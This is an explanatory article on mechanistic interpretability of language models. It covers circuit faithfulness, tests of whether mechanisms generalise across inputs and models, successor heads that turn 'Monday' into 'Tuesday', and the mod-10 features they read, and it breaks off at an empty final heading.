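# Successor heads and other language model mechanisms that hold across inputs

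## What it means for a mechanism to hold across inputs

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's output by studying the components inside the network. Much of their work concerns language models, which predict what comes next in a text. They typically pick one narrow behaviour, write a few hundred prompts that bring it out, and search for the components responsible. Often one component does something that can be described in a few words, such as copying a word or stepping to the next item in a list. The description is general, but the evidence for it usually comes from a single style of prompt, and the description often fails when someone tries another style.

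A mechanism is *input-general* if it performs the same operation on a wide range of inputs, including kinds that researchers didn't use to find it. Some mechanisms have done fairly well on tests of this, including the successor head, a component that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". How well a mechanism fits the definition depends on what researchers measure, and understanding those measurements requires a rough picture of the models' internals.

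### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in many of the small models researchers study). The embedding, a matrix written W_E, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP, and each of these computes a new vector and adds it to the one already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the running sum at each token the *residual stream*, and most later work describes transformers in that paper's terms.

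After the last layer, the unembedding, W_U, turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). It is therefore meaningful to say that one head added 1.5 to the logit of a particular word, although a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the arithmetic a little.

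An MLP layer transforms the vector at each token without using the vectors at other tokens. Each of its many neurons computes a single number from the current vector, then adds its own fixed output vector multiplied by that number.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position *i*, a head gives a weight to every position *j* up to and including *i*, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is

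$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* and $a_{ij}$ is the weight. Two separate sets of numbers do the work here. The QK circuit fixes the weights, which is to say where the head attends. The OV circuit, the matrix W_OV, fixes what the head writes once it attends to a given token.

The output of a head's OV circuit doesn't depend on the position the head writes to. If two positions attend equally to the same earlier token, the head writes the same thing to both. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors. For example, a head that uses an earlier "keep" to make both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely. The same property makes what a head writes somewhat consistent across contexts, but where the head attends may not be consistent, since almost anything in the prompt can affect it.

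### Ablation, patching and circuits

Components can be inactive, duplicate one another or cancel out, so researchers learn what a component does by interfering with it. *Ablation* removes its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average over some dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. Ferrando and colleagues point out that zeros can push a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, so the damage may have little to do with the component's usual function. They also note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

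*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one prompt's run into another's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on a prompt without the relevant information, and a patched run that repeats one of these with one component's vector copied from the other. Suppose the clean prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the corrupt prompt is "Rome is the capital of". If copying one vector from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France, that vector was enough to account for the difference. Copying the corresponding vector from the Rome run into the Paris run tests whether the model needs the original vector to predict France.

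A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. *Faithfulness* puts a number on this. In the version that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

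where *m* is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Take a model that scores 4.0 when intact and 0.5 with every circuit component ablated. A circuit that scores 3.3 on one prompt template has a faithfulness of 2.8 / 3.5, or 0.8. If the same circuit scores 1.2 on another template, with the other two figures unchanged, its faithfulness there is 0.7 / 3.5, or 0.2.

Somebody who only counted right answers might not notice the failure on the second template, because a logit difference of 1.2 still makes the correct token about three times as likely as the wrong one. In the intact model, it is about 55 times as likely. Pooling the two templates also hides the failure. If nine prompts in ten follow the first template, faithfulness over the whole set is 0.74.

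The faithfulness score can go above 1, when the circuit alone beats the full model, and below 0, when it does worse than the empty baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs it with completeness, the score when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is kept. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Both scores depend on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed this on well-known circuits, including the one for indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two named people receives something.

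A high faithfulness score doesn't establish that there is only one mechanism, either. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using prompts that were half sums and half "entity binding" questions, which ask what object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. But a circuit found from the sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found from the boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums, so the search on the mixture had combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

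### Many inputs, many models, and algorithms

Researchers who call a mechanism general may mean that it works on many inputs, that it recurs in many models, or that it computes answers with an algorithm instead of retrieving them from a lookup table. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) explains lookup tables with the multiplication grid that children learn. A grid from 1×1 to 12×12 has every answer in that range but no entry for 13×12. Correct answers within the range cannot show whether a system is multiplying or looking answers up, because any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a table.

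A mechanism can recur across models without holding across inputs. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path in every transformer, from embedding to unembedding, that helps store which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This pair will recur across models trained on enough English news, because learning it helps them predict the text, but it is one stored answer to one input.

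A head's OV circuit could store, separately for each of the twelve months, the month that comes next. The head would then work on every month, in any sentence where it attends to one. It would still be using a lookup table, but testing it on other months couldn't show this because there are only twelve. There is also no guarantee that a second model, trained from different random starting weights, would keep all twelve entries in one head.

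Small transformers trained by Makou and colleagues provide an artificial example of an algorithm that is narrow in its inputs. Their task had two cues. One required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy whatever followed it. The other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of pairs. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The copying rule cannot be a table of memorised answers, because the answer exists only in the prompt. It is narrow because it runs only when the right cue is present, and training on ordinary text would give a model no reason to learn that cue.

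Real mechanisms can fall between a lookup table and an algorithm. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested copying in Pythia, a family of openly released models of different sizes, using sequences of randomly sampled tokens that the models could not have memorised from natural text. Every Pythia model above 400 million parameters copied them almost perfectly. But the paper does not conclude that the copying is a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of the task structure or token statistics. Yetman considers another intermediate design, a "fuzzy" table that groups inputs by shared features. For example, an English–French table that groups words by their letter pairs would put the unfamiliar "kitty" beside "kitten" and return *chaton*. Such a table can handle inputs it has not stored, but only when they sufficiently resemble its stored entries.

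### How researchers test for generality

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that an ablation or patching experiment supports a claim only about the prompts it used. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as asserting more than the evidence supported. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad findings. For example, "the circuit" suggests that there is only one. Four kinds of test can provide broader evidence, but each leaves something untested.

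Multiplying the weights of the embedding, the OV circuit and the unembedding gives a table of how a head would change the logit of every possible next token after attending to each possible source token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own logit. By their summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. They warned that the statistic measures copying on average, so a matrix can count as copying while lowering some tokens' own logits. For a short list such as the weekdays, a researcher can check every entry instead of relying on a summary.

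A major advantage of this test is that no prompt template can bias it. However, it doesn't show whether the head ever attends to the tokens in question, or whether later components cancel the head's output. It is also less exact for heads in later layers, because earlier components have already added to a token's vector by the time these heads read it.

**Held-out kinds of input.** Researchers can find a mechanism using one kind of input and then test it on another. Whole models can be tested in the same way. Yetman's leading example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. After training on games that left out a quarter of the possible game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on unrestricted games, compared with 99.99% for the original model at its best. A table of memorised games could hardly have done that. Yetman considers such results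 highly suggestive but not conclusive about the process inside the model, and they don't identify the component responsible.

**Transfer between prompt formats.** A *transfer test* takes a circuit found on one kind of prompt and measures its faithfulness on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not the task. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The exception was completing a repeated sequence, where the circuits in all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

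Comparing circuits' parts without testing whether the circuits transfer can be very misleading. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, yet connections found with one group of tokens helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to have come from the search procedure, which has to choose among interchangeable connections. Makou and colleagues also caution that transfer tests can mislead, because many evaluations keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, and a circuit with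 that many extra connections will pass a transfer test on almost any inputs.

Researchers can also run the model on ordinary text, such as books or web pages, ablate the component, and see which predictions get worse. Because nobody chose the text to suit the hypothesis, this is the best check on whether the mechanism matters outside prompts designed to test it. It can also reveal functions that no one was looking for. A small effect is hard to interpret, though, because the component may do little or, as Ferrando and colleagues describe, other components may compensate for its loss.

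### From one model to another

All four tests can be run inside a single model, and whether the result carries over to other models is a separate question. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist for papers, under which a report that one model behaved in some way at one time is an existence proof. Attributing a capacity or trait to the model already counts as a claim that generalises, which authors have to justify.

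Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. Head 1 in layer 3 of one model doesn't correspond to head 1 in layer 3 of another, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Looser comparisons can also mislead. When Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a model trained to predict steps in formal proofs, the versions appeared to share most of their important heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

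Trott's answer is to say along which axis the correspondence holds, and he proposes five:

- *functional*: components in both models do the same job;
- *developmental*: they appear at similar points in training;
- *positional*: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth;
- *relational*: they interact with other components in the same way;
- *configurational*: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or internal vectors.

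Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The others add confidence and make it possible to state how two models differ.

His test case is the "1-back" head, which attends to the immediately preceding token. He took four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each in nine versions that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. He ran them on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and averaged, for each head, the share of attention that went one token back. In every size, 1-back attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens of text. Its growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. In larger models it started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The location of the heads was much less consistent than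 the timing. Even among the 14-million-parameter versions, some formed their 1-back heads in layer 3 and others in layer 4.

Trott acknowledges that this is an easy case, since the behaviour is simple and the models are closely related. The more serious limit is that he measured only where the heads attend. He did not test what they write or what the model uses it for, so the study leaves out the one axis he considers indispensable. He responds to the objection that automated tools will soon map every new model from scratch by arguing that somebody would still need terms for comparing the maps. His scheme also concerns models much more than inputs. He defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and acknowledges in a footnote that particular prompts could be another source of variation.

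Later studies have examined this question with more retrained models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of heads that help to resolve ambiguous words, repeated its experiments across the seeds of Pythia-14M and its full analysis in Pythia-410M. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of GPT-style model from scratch, with 50 copies of each small design and 5 of each larger one, which was the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, and averaged the similarity over all the copies.

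Heads in the middle layers matched worst. In one eight-layer design, average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and letting heads match across layers improved it only slightly. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter most within their layer. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads noticeably more consistent. The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did. An operation could therefore persist across retraining even if the heads that perform it change, but Bali and colleagues, like Trott, compared heads only by where they attend.

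## How a successor head turns Monday into Tuesday

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues (2023) tried to find the parts of the model that do this, using seven prompts, one for each day of the week. One of the heads they found did more than the task required, which led to the study of successor heads in other models.

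### The weekday circuit

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Gould, Ho and colleagues ablated all 144 heads one at a time. Ablating head 10.3 (head 3 of layer 10, counting from zero) hurt performance most under two of their three kinds of ablation. They examined individual heads with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a component's output to show which tokens it favours. Head 10.3 is mainly a copying head. It attends to the day in the prompt with a weight of 0.71, and its top token is that day on six of the seven prompts.

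Head 9.1 was the only head whose output ranked the correct next day above the other six days on every prompt. It was not a good predictor by itself, since the correct day was only occasionally among its top three tokens in the whole vocabulary, and some of the tokens ranked above it looked irrelevant.

Gould, Ho and colleagues then removed nearly everything else from the model. They kept the MLP of layer 0, heads 9.1 and 10.3, and the MLP of layer 9, which lowers the score of the day already in the prompt. They also made both heads attend only to that day. These four components gave the right answer to all seven prompts.

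The same small circuit also worked on months, which had played no part in its design. It was right for 11 of the 12, and its one error was to produce "Aug" instead of "August" after "July". The intact model did badly on number prompts, and its probability for the right answer fell towards zero as the numbers grew. But a simpler circuit built around head 9.1, again with its attention fixed by hand, answered 83 of 100 prompts correctly for the numbers 1 to 100. So the head's weights contained an operation that the full model did not use on those prompts.

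With the attention fixed, head 9.1 only multiplies its input by one matrix, its OV circuit. Gould, Ho and colleagues ended by asking how that matrix works and how far its ability extends. In December 2023, Gould, Ong and colleagues took up both questions in *Successor Heads*, which gave this kind of head its name.

### The path from "Monday" to "Tuesday"

Gould and colleagues describe the head's effect with a product of weights:

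$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The formula runs from right to left. In GPT-2 Small, "Monday" goes through it as follows:

1. The embedding W_E supplies the vector for "Monday", which has 768 numbers.
2. The first MLP layer, MLP₀, turns this into a different vector of the same length.
3. The head's OV matrix turns that vector into what the head would write if it attended to "Monday" and nothing else. Each head in GPT-2 Small works internally with only 64 numbers, so most of the information in the vector cannot get through.
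4. The unembedding W_U converts the result into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

In a successor head, "Tuesday" then scores higher than any other weekday, including "Monday". Repeating the steps for every token gives a table like the ones Elhage and colleagues searched for copying heads. The weekdays take up a seven-by-seven block of this table, where each row is a day the head reads and each column is a day it might promote. In a successor head, the largest value in each row is one place to the right of the diagonal, except in the Sunday row, where it is in the first column, under Monday.

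Elhage and colleagues went straight from the embedding to the head, without an MLP in between. Including the MLP makes sense because heads in later layers never receive the raw embedding. In the weekday study, removing the first MLP layer also hurt the model far more than removing any other. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Ameisen and Batson (2024) noticed that the vectors for numbers, days and similar tokens change sharply between the embedding and the output of the first MLP layer. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of another head in GPT-2 Small, uses the same product of weights and calls the processed vector the token's "effective embedding".

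To check whether the MLP steps from Monday to Tuesday and the head only copies the result, Gould and colleagues took the head out of the path and unembedded the MLP's output directly. This produced the right successor less than 1% of the time. The step therefore needs the head, although the MLP may well put the token into a form that makes the step possible.

### The successor score

To compare heads, Gould and colleagues assembled a test set of ordinal sequences, which are lists of tokens with a fixed order. It has eight parts: numerals up to 200, number words such as "three", ordinals such as "third", weekdays, months, abbreviated weekdays, abbreviated months, and letters. Unlike the numbers, the weekdays and months are cyclic, so the successor of "Sunday" is "Monday" and that of "December" is "January".

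The successor score of a head *h* is the share of test tokens for which the head ranks the true next item first in its sequence. If $\ell_h(u \mid t)$ is the score that the path through *h* gives to token *u* after reading token *t*, then

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\#\{t : \ell_h(\text{next}(t) \mid t) > \ell_h(u \mid t) \text{ for every other } u \text{ in the sequence}\}}{\#\{t\}}$$

Gould and colleagues count a head as a successor head if it scores above one half, which is far above chance. A head that ranked the items at random would get about one right per sequence, however long the sequence was, or at most 3% across eight sequences with more than 264 tokens. A perfect copying head would score zero, because it would always rank the input token above its successor.

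The measure is lenient in one respect, because "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other six days of the week, not the rest of the vocabulary. Head 9.1, for example, ordered the days correctly but ranked unrelated tokens above them. A high score is evidence that a head promotes the right token over the others in its sequence, but not that the head could produce the answer alone.

The test set is mostly numerals. It has 200 of them but only 64 weekdays, months, abbreviations and letters combined, and the number words and ordinals that fit into single tokens don't add many more. A head that could only increment numerals would still pass the threshold. The separate scores for each type of sequence, which Gould and colleagues also charted, are therefore better evidence of a general operation than the total is. The earlier work on head 9.1 is also evidence of one, because researchers used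 weekdays to find that head and only later discovered that it could handle numbers.

### Successor heads in other models

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in three families of models, GPT-2, Pythia and Meta's Llama-2, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their comparison is broader than Trott's study of 1-back heads, and it also covers what the heads would write, which he did not measure. Two heads with high successor scores match in this respect, wherever they sit in their models.

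Successor heads are rare, at least in Pythia-1.4B, where Gould and colleagues examined this most closely. The best head in that model, L12H0 (head 0 of layer 12), scores eight times as high as the runner-up. Since no score can exceed 1, the runner-up scores at most 0.125, well below the threshold, which leaves L12H0 as the one clear candidate.

GPT-2 Large is an exception, because none of its heads scores above one half. It may still be able to continue a list by dividing the work among several heads, each too weak or too specialised to score that high, or by doing more of the work in its MLP layers. The successor score is measured one head at a time, so it would miss either arrangement. Still, not every sufficiently large language model forms a successor head, even in a family where other sizes do.

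Ameisen and Batson repeated the search in an 18-layer model. Their test tokens included Roman numerals as well as ordinary numerals, number words, letters, days and months. They ran the sequences through the model, took the vectors after the first MLP layer, and passed these through the OV circuit of each head. Their scoring was stricter than in the original search because the successor had to score higher than every other token in the test set, not just those in its own sequence. The best head still got about 80% of the tokens right.

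The second-best head scored about 60%, so this model has at least two strong successor heads, whereas Pythia-1.4B has one. The second-best head's mistakes were mostly tokens from a similar category, with numbers leading to other numbers and calendar words to other calendar words. The best head also mixed up related tokens to some extent. After "1" it favoured "2" most, but it also raised the scores of "two", "second" and "February", along with later numerals such as "3" and "4". It nearly always lowered the scores of earlier items in the same list.

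Ameisen and Batson looked for patterns that several heads share by flattening each head's table into a single row and applying independent component analysis, a statistical method that breaks data into a small number of recurring patterns. This represents each head as a weighted sum of the patterns. One pattern was close to succession, with "1" leading to "2", "two" and "second". Another was close to copying, and a few others promoted a whole category, such as English number words and numerals, regardless of order. The heads with the highest successor scores also had the largest weights on the succession pattern. This suggests that being a successor head is partly a matter of degree, and that the threshold of one half is a convenient cutoff.

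None of this shows whether a successor head stores each answer separately or uses something the sequences have in common. To find out, Gould and colleagues examined the heads' input vectors. They found mod-10 features, which are directions shared by items whose positions in their sequences have the same last digit.

### When the heads form

Gould and colleagues also scored heads at successive checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. They saw no abrupt jump (a "phase change") like the one researchers have reported for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

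Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed successor heads through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used a task in which the model should continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. A head that promotes later numbers helps with this task. At each checkpoint, they extracted a circuit for the task and measured how strongly its heads behaved like successor heads.

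Successor behaviour appeared at a similar point in training in models of different sizes, soon after about 2 billion tokens. Trott saw 1-back attention emerge at around the same point. All the Pythia models train on the same data, though, so the shared timing may reflect how often counting helps predict that data. Tigges and colleagues mention a similar theory, that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. Their method also counts only the heads that take part in the year task, so it would miss any other successor heads.

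Later in training, successor behaviour in the circuits declined, but performance on the year task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with a larger effect. In Pythia-160M, head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training but lost the role towards the end, as head 11.0 gained it.

A study of the finished model alone would not reveal this history, which shows that a successor head can be temporary even in a model that keeps the ability. Tigges and colleagues showed that in their best-understood circuit, for indirect object identification, the overall algorithm stayed stable while individual heads changed. They did not run the same test on succession, so the claim that its algorithm also stayed stable rests on the steady performance and the well-timed replacement in one model.

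### What the weights show and what they leave out

Unlike a test on one prompt template, the successor score covers every item in a sequence and applies the same measure to every head in every model. It can also find abilities that a template test would miss. GPT-2 Small fails on the number prompts, so a researcher who began with them might have stopped there, although the model's head 9.1 can increment most numbers up to 100.

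The table's main weakness is that it leaves out context. *Copy Suppression* states that this kind of table assumes that the head attends to a single token and that the vector at that token contains information about that token only. Real text often violates both assumptions. The word "second" has one row in the table, whether it means the ordinal or the unit of time. An item that takes several tokens, such as "twenty-one", has no row.

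Ameisen and Batson point out that a high-scoring head's output might be too small to matter, or might affect later components in ways unrelated to succession that outweigh its direct effect. To test for this, they ran their model on full sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", replaced each head's output with its average, and measured how far the score of the correct next item fell. The three heads with the strongest succession pattern ranked first, third and fifth by this measure. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5, much earlier than the successor heads, which were in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson think the early heads may influence where the successor heads attend, or act through later MLP layers. A faster method that estimates each head's importance ranked the same head first but otherwise agreed poorly with the other rankings.

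These results show that inspecting the weights can reveal which heads matter, at least when the text is only an ordinal sequence. In other text, the head must first attend to the item. In the weekday prompts, head 9.1 gives the day an average attention weight of only 0.21, and most of the rest goes to the beginning-of-text token. The day therefore contributes only about a fifth of what the table suggests. When Gould, Ho and colleagues forced all the head's attention onto the day, the model's answers improved.

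By the end of layer 8, the model's leading candidate for the next word is usually "tomorrow". Gould, Ho and colleagues also found that the strength of this candidate controls how much the head attends to the day. When they added five times the unembedding vector for "tomorrow" to the residual stream at that point, the head's attention to the day rose from 0.21 to 0.59. When they subtracted the same amount, it fell to 0.03, and the probability of the correct answer dropped sharply. How much of the successor operation reaches the output therefore depends on what the model has already worked out from the prompt, which the table of weights does not show.

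Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried to identify successor heads by where they attend. The study used three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which divides each MLP layer into 64 "experts" and uses eight per token. The prompts were 118 lists of five consecutive days, months, ordinals or numbers. In these lists the item to increment is the last one shown, so Xu looked for heads that attend from that token to itself. Xu then ablated the top five in each model and compared the damage with that from ablating ten random sets of five other heads in the same layers.

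| Model | Accuracy when intact | Change after ablating the five selected heads | Average change after ablating five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 points | −21.0 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 points | −57.5 points |
| OLMoE | 76.3% | −1.7 points | −21.3 points |

All the selected heads in OLMo are in layer 0, where the model does its basic processing of the input, and removing almost any five heads from that layer is destructive. In OLMoE, ablating the selected heads had little effect, but ablating a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered the score by 57.6 points. The top candidate in Pythia 1B was a poor example of the pattern Xu was looking for, since it gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current token.

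Xu concludes that the attention signature of a successor head varies between models. But Xu never examined what the selected heads write, so the study doesn't show whether these models contain heads with high successor scores, or how ablating those heads would affect the lists. The weekday prompts also give a reason to doubt that one attention pattern could serve as a signature, because the successor head should attend to the current token in a bare list but has to attend to the day, several tokens back, in "If today is Monday, tomorrow is".

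## The mod-10 features and how far they reach

If a model represents "3", "third" and "March" with a shared component, a successor head could increment all three with the same operation. Gould and colleagues looked for such a component in the vectors that the successor head of Pythia-1.4B reads. They found one that encodes the last digit of an item's position in its sequence. It accounts for much of what the head does with numbers and some of what it does with months, but not for how the head increments weekdays or letters.

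### Position and sequence type

"Fifth" and "May" are both the fifth item of a sequence. If the model's vectors reflect this, the vector for the item at position *i* of a sequence of type *s* might be roughly a sum,

$$x_{i,s} \approx p_i + t_s$$

with one part for the position and one for the type. This would be an economical arrangement, since twelve positions in eight types of sequence make 96 items but need only 20 parts. It would also allow swaps. The position part of "fifth" plus the type part of "January" should give the vector for "May".

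In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues fitted linear maps that extract the two parts from an item's vector. When they recombined parts from pairs of items held out of the fitting, the result decoded to the right item every time. Decoding was also nearly perfect when the position came from a Roman numeral. For example, the position from "V" and the other part from "January" should give "May".

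Researchers fit the decoder for this purpose, however, and it isn't part of the model. A harder test is to pass the recombined vector through the successor head, which should turn the combination of "fifth" and "January" into "June". Accuracy fell to 0.90 on the held-out pairs and to 0.125 when the position came from a Roman numeral. The vector evidently contains the Roman numeral's position, since a linear map can recover it, but the head mostly fails to use it. One possible reason is that a fitted map can use all 2,048 numbers in the vector, while a head in Pythia-1.4B works internally with only 128. The position of "V" may lie mostly in directions that the head discards.

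The sum also explains a kind of error that turned up in another model. The OV circuit and the unembedding are both linear, so a head's response to a sum is the sum of its responses. The score of an output token *u* is then

$$\ell(u \mid i, s) \approx u \cdot W_{OV}\,p_i + u \cdot W_{OV}\,t_s$$

where *u* also stands for that token's vector in the unembedding. The first term can favour everything at the next position, in whatever sequence. The second can favour everything in the same sequence, at whatever position. Only the true successor gains from both. After "1", the token "2" should therefore come first, with "two", "second" and "February" behind it on the strength of their position, and "3" and "4" on the strength of their type. Those are the tokens that Ameisen and Batson saw their best head promote.

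Ameisen and Batson also think their succession and category patterns are consistent with a split into position and type. However, they found both patterns in tables of head outputs and did not decompose the vectors themselves.

### Ten features from a sparse autoencoder

Knowing that there is a position part doesn't settle what it looks like. It could hold a separate direction for each position, a single scale running from low to high, or something built from digits. To take it apart, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form as

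$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here *x* is the model's vector and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The list *z* holds one strength for each direction in the dictionary, and the function σ makes all the strengths nonnegative and most of them zero. The directions, called features, are the columns of $W_{dec}$. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and $\hat{x}$, often with an added penalty for using many features at once. The inputs are unlabeled, so a feature that lines up with a digit reflects structure already present in the model's vectors.

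Ten features each matched a different last digit. The feature for 5 matches "5", "15" and "125", as well as "fifth". The ten are called mod-10 features because a number mod 10 is its remainder when divided by 10, which is its last digit.

The features are clearly related to the last digit, but the fit is far from exact. Averaged over 100 training runs of the autoencoder, items with the same last digit shared their most important feature 58.5% of the time, compared with about 10% if ten features were assigned at random.

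Averaging over many runs is sensible because the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in the random seed shared just 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between autoencoders with fewer features. They trained 96 of them on a middle layer of GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average.

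The features that failed to reappear in that study still spanned much the same region of the model's space from run to run. Two autoencoders can therefore find the same information in the same region but divide it into different features. Something similar may explain the 58.5%. If the last digit occupies a small region, one run might learn a feature for each of the ten digits, while another learns a feature for even numbers and a few more to tell the digits apart. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to break up a model's vectors, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. On that view, the ten features need support from other methods.

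### A probe for the last digit

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Here the label is the last digit, and the probe has one direction for each of the ten digits. Gould and colleagues compared these directions with the autoencoder's features and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the similarity is rarely more than a few hundredths away from 0. Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. The two methods therefore produced similar directions, even though the autoencoder didn't use labels.

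The probe also gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens it had not seen, none of them written in digits. A probe that had only learned how numerals look could not have done this, so the model must represent the last digit of "third" in roughly the same way as the last digit of "3".

The finding extends beyond Pythia. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read the last digit almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. They also explain why a successful probe is better evidence than a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. They found such a pattern in every system they examined, including a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The pattern was stronger in an LSTM, an older kind of network, than in a transformer trained on the same data. Yet their probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and stayed at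 chance on the LSTM, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Their proof that this can happen uses a very simple made-up embedding. Write a number as *n* = 10*m* + *r*, where *r* is the last digit, and represent it by the single value

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

If *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, the numbers from 0 to 999 fall into ten tight bunches, one for each last digit, and a classifier can separate them easily. If *A* = 1 and *B* = 10, then *e*(*n*) = *n*, the ordinary number line, where the numbers ending in 7 are scattered among all the others and a linear classifier can hardly pick them out. The component that repeats every ten numbers depends only on *A*, so it is equally strong in both cases, but the values of *e*(*n*) for numbers with the same last digit are much more spread out in the second.

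Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to see what lets a model learn a usable last digit. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies, the repeating pattern survived but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Allowing at most two numbers in each training sequence made the probe much less accurate. Models seem to learn the last digit from the words and other numbers around a number. Numbered lists and tables are a likely source, and a successor head would also be useful in such text.

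### Neurons with a period of ten

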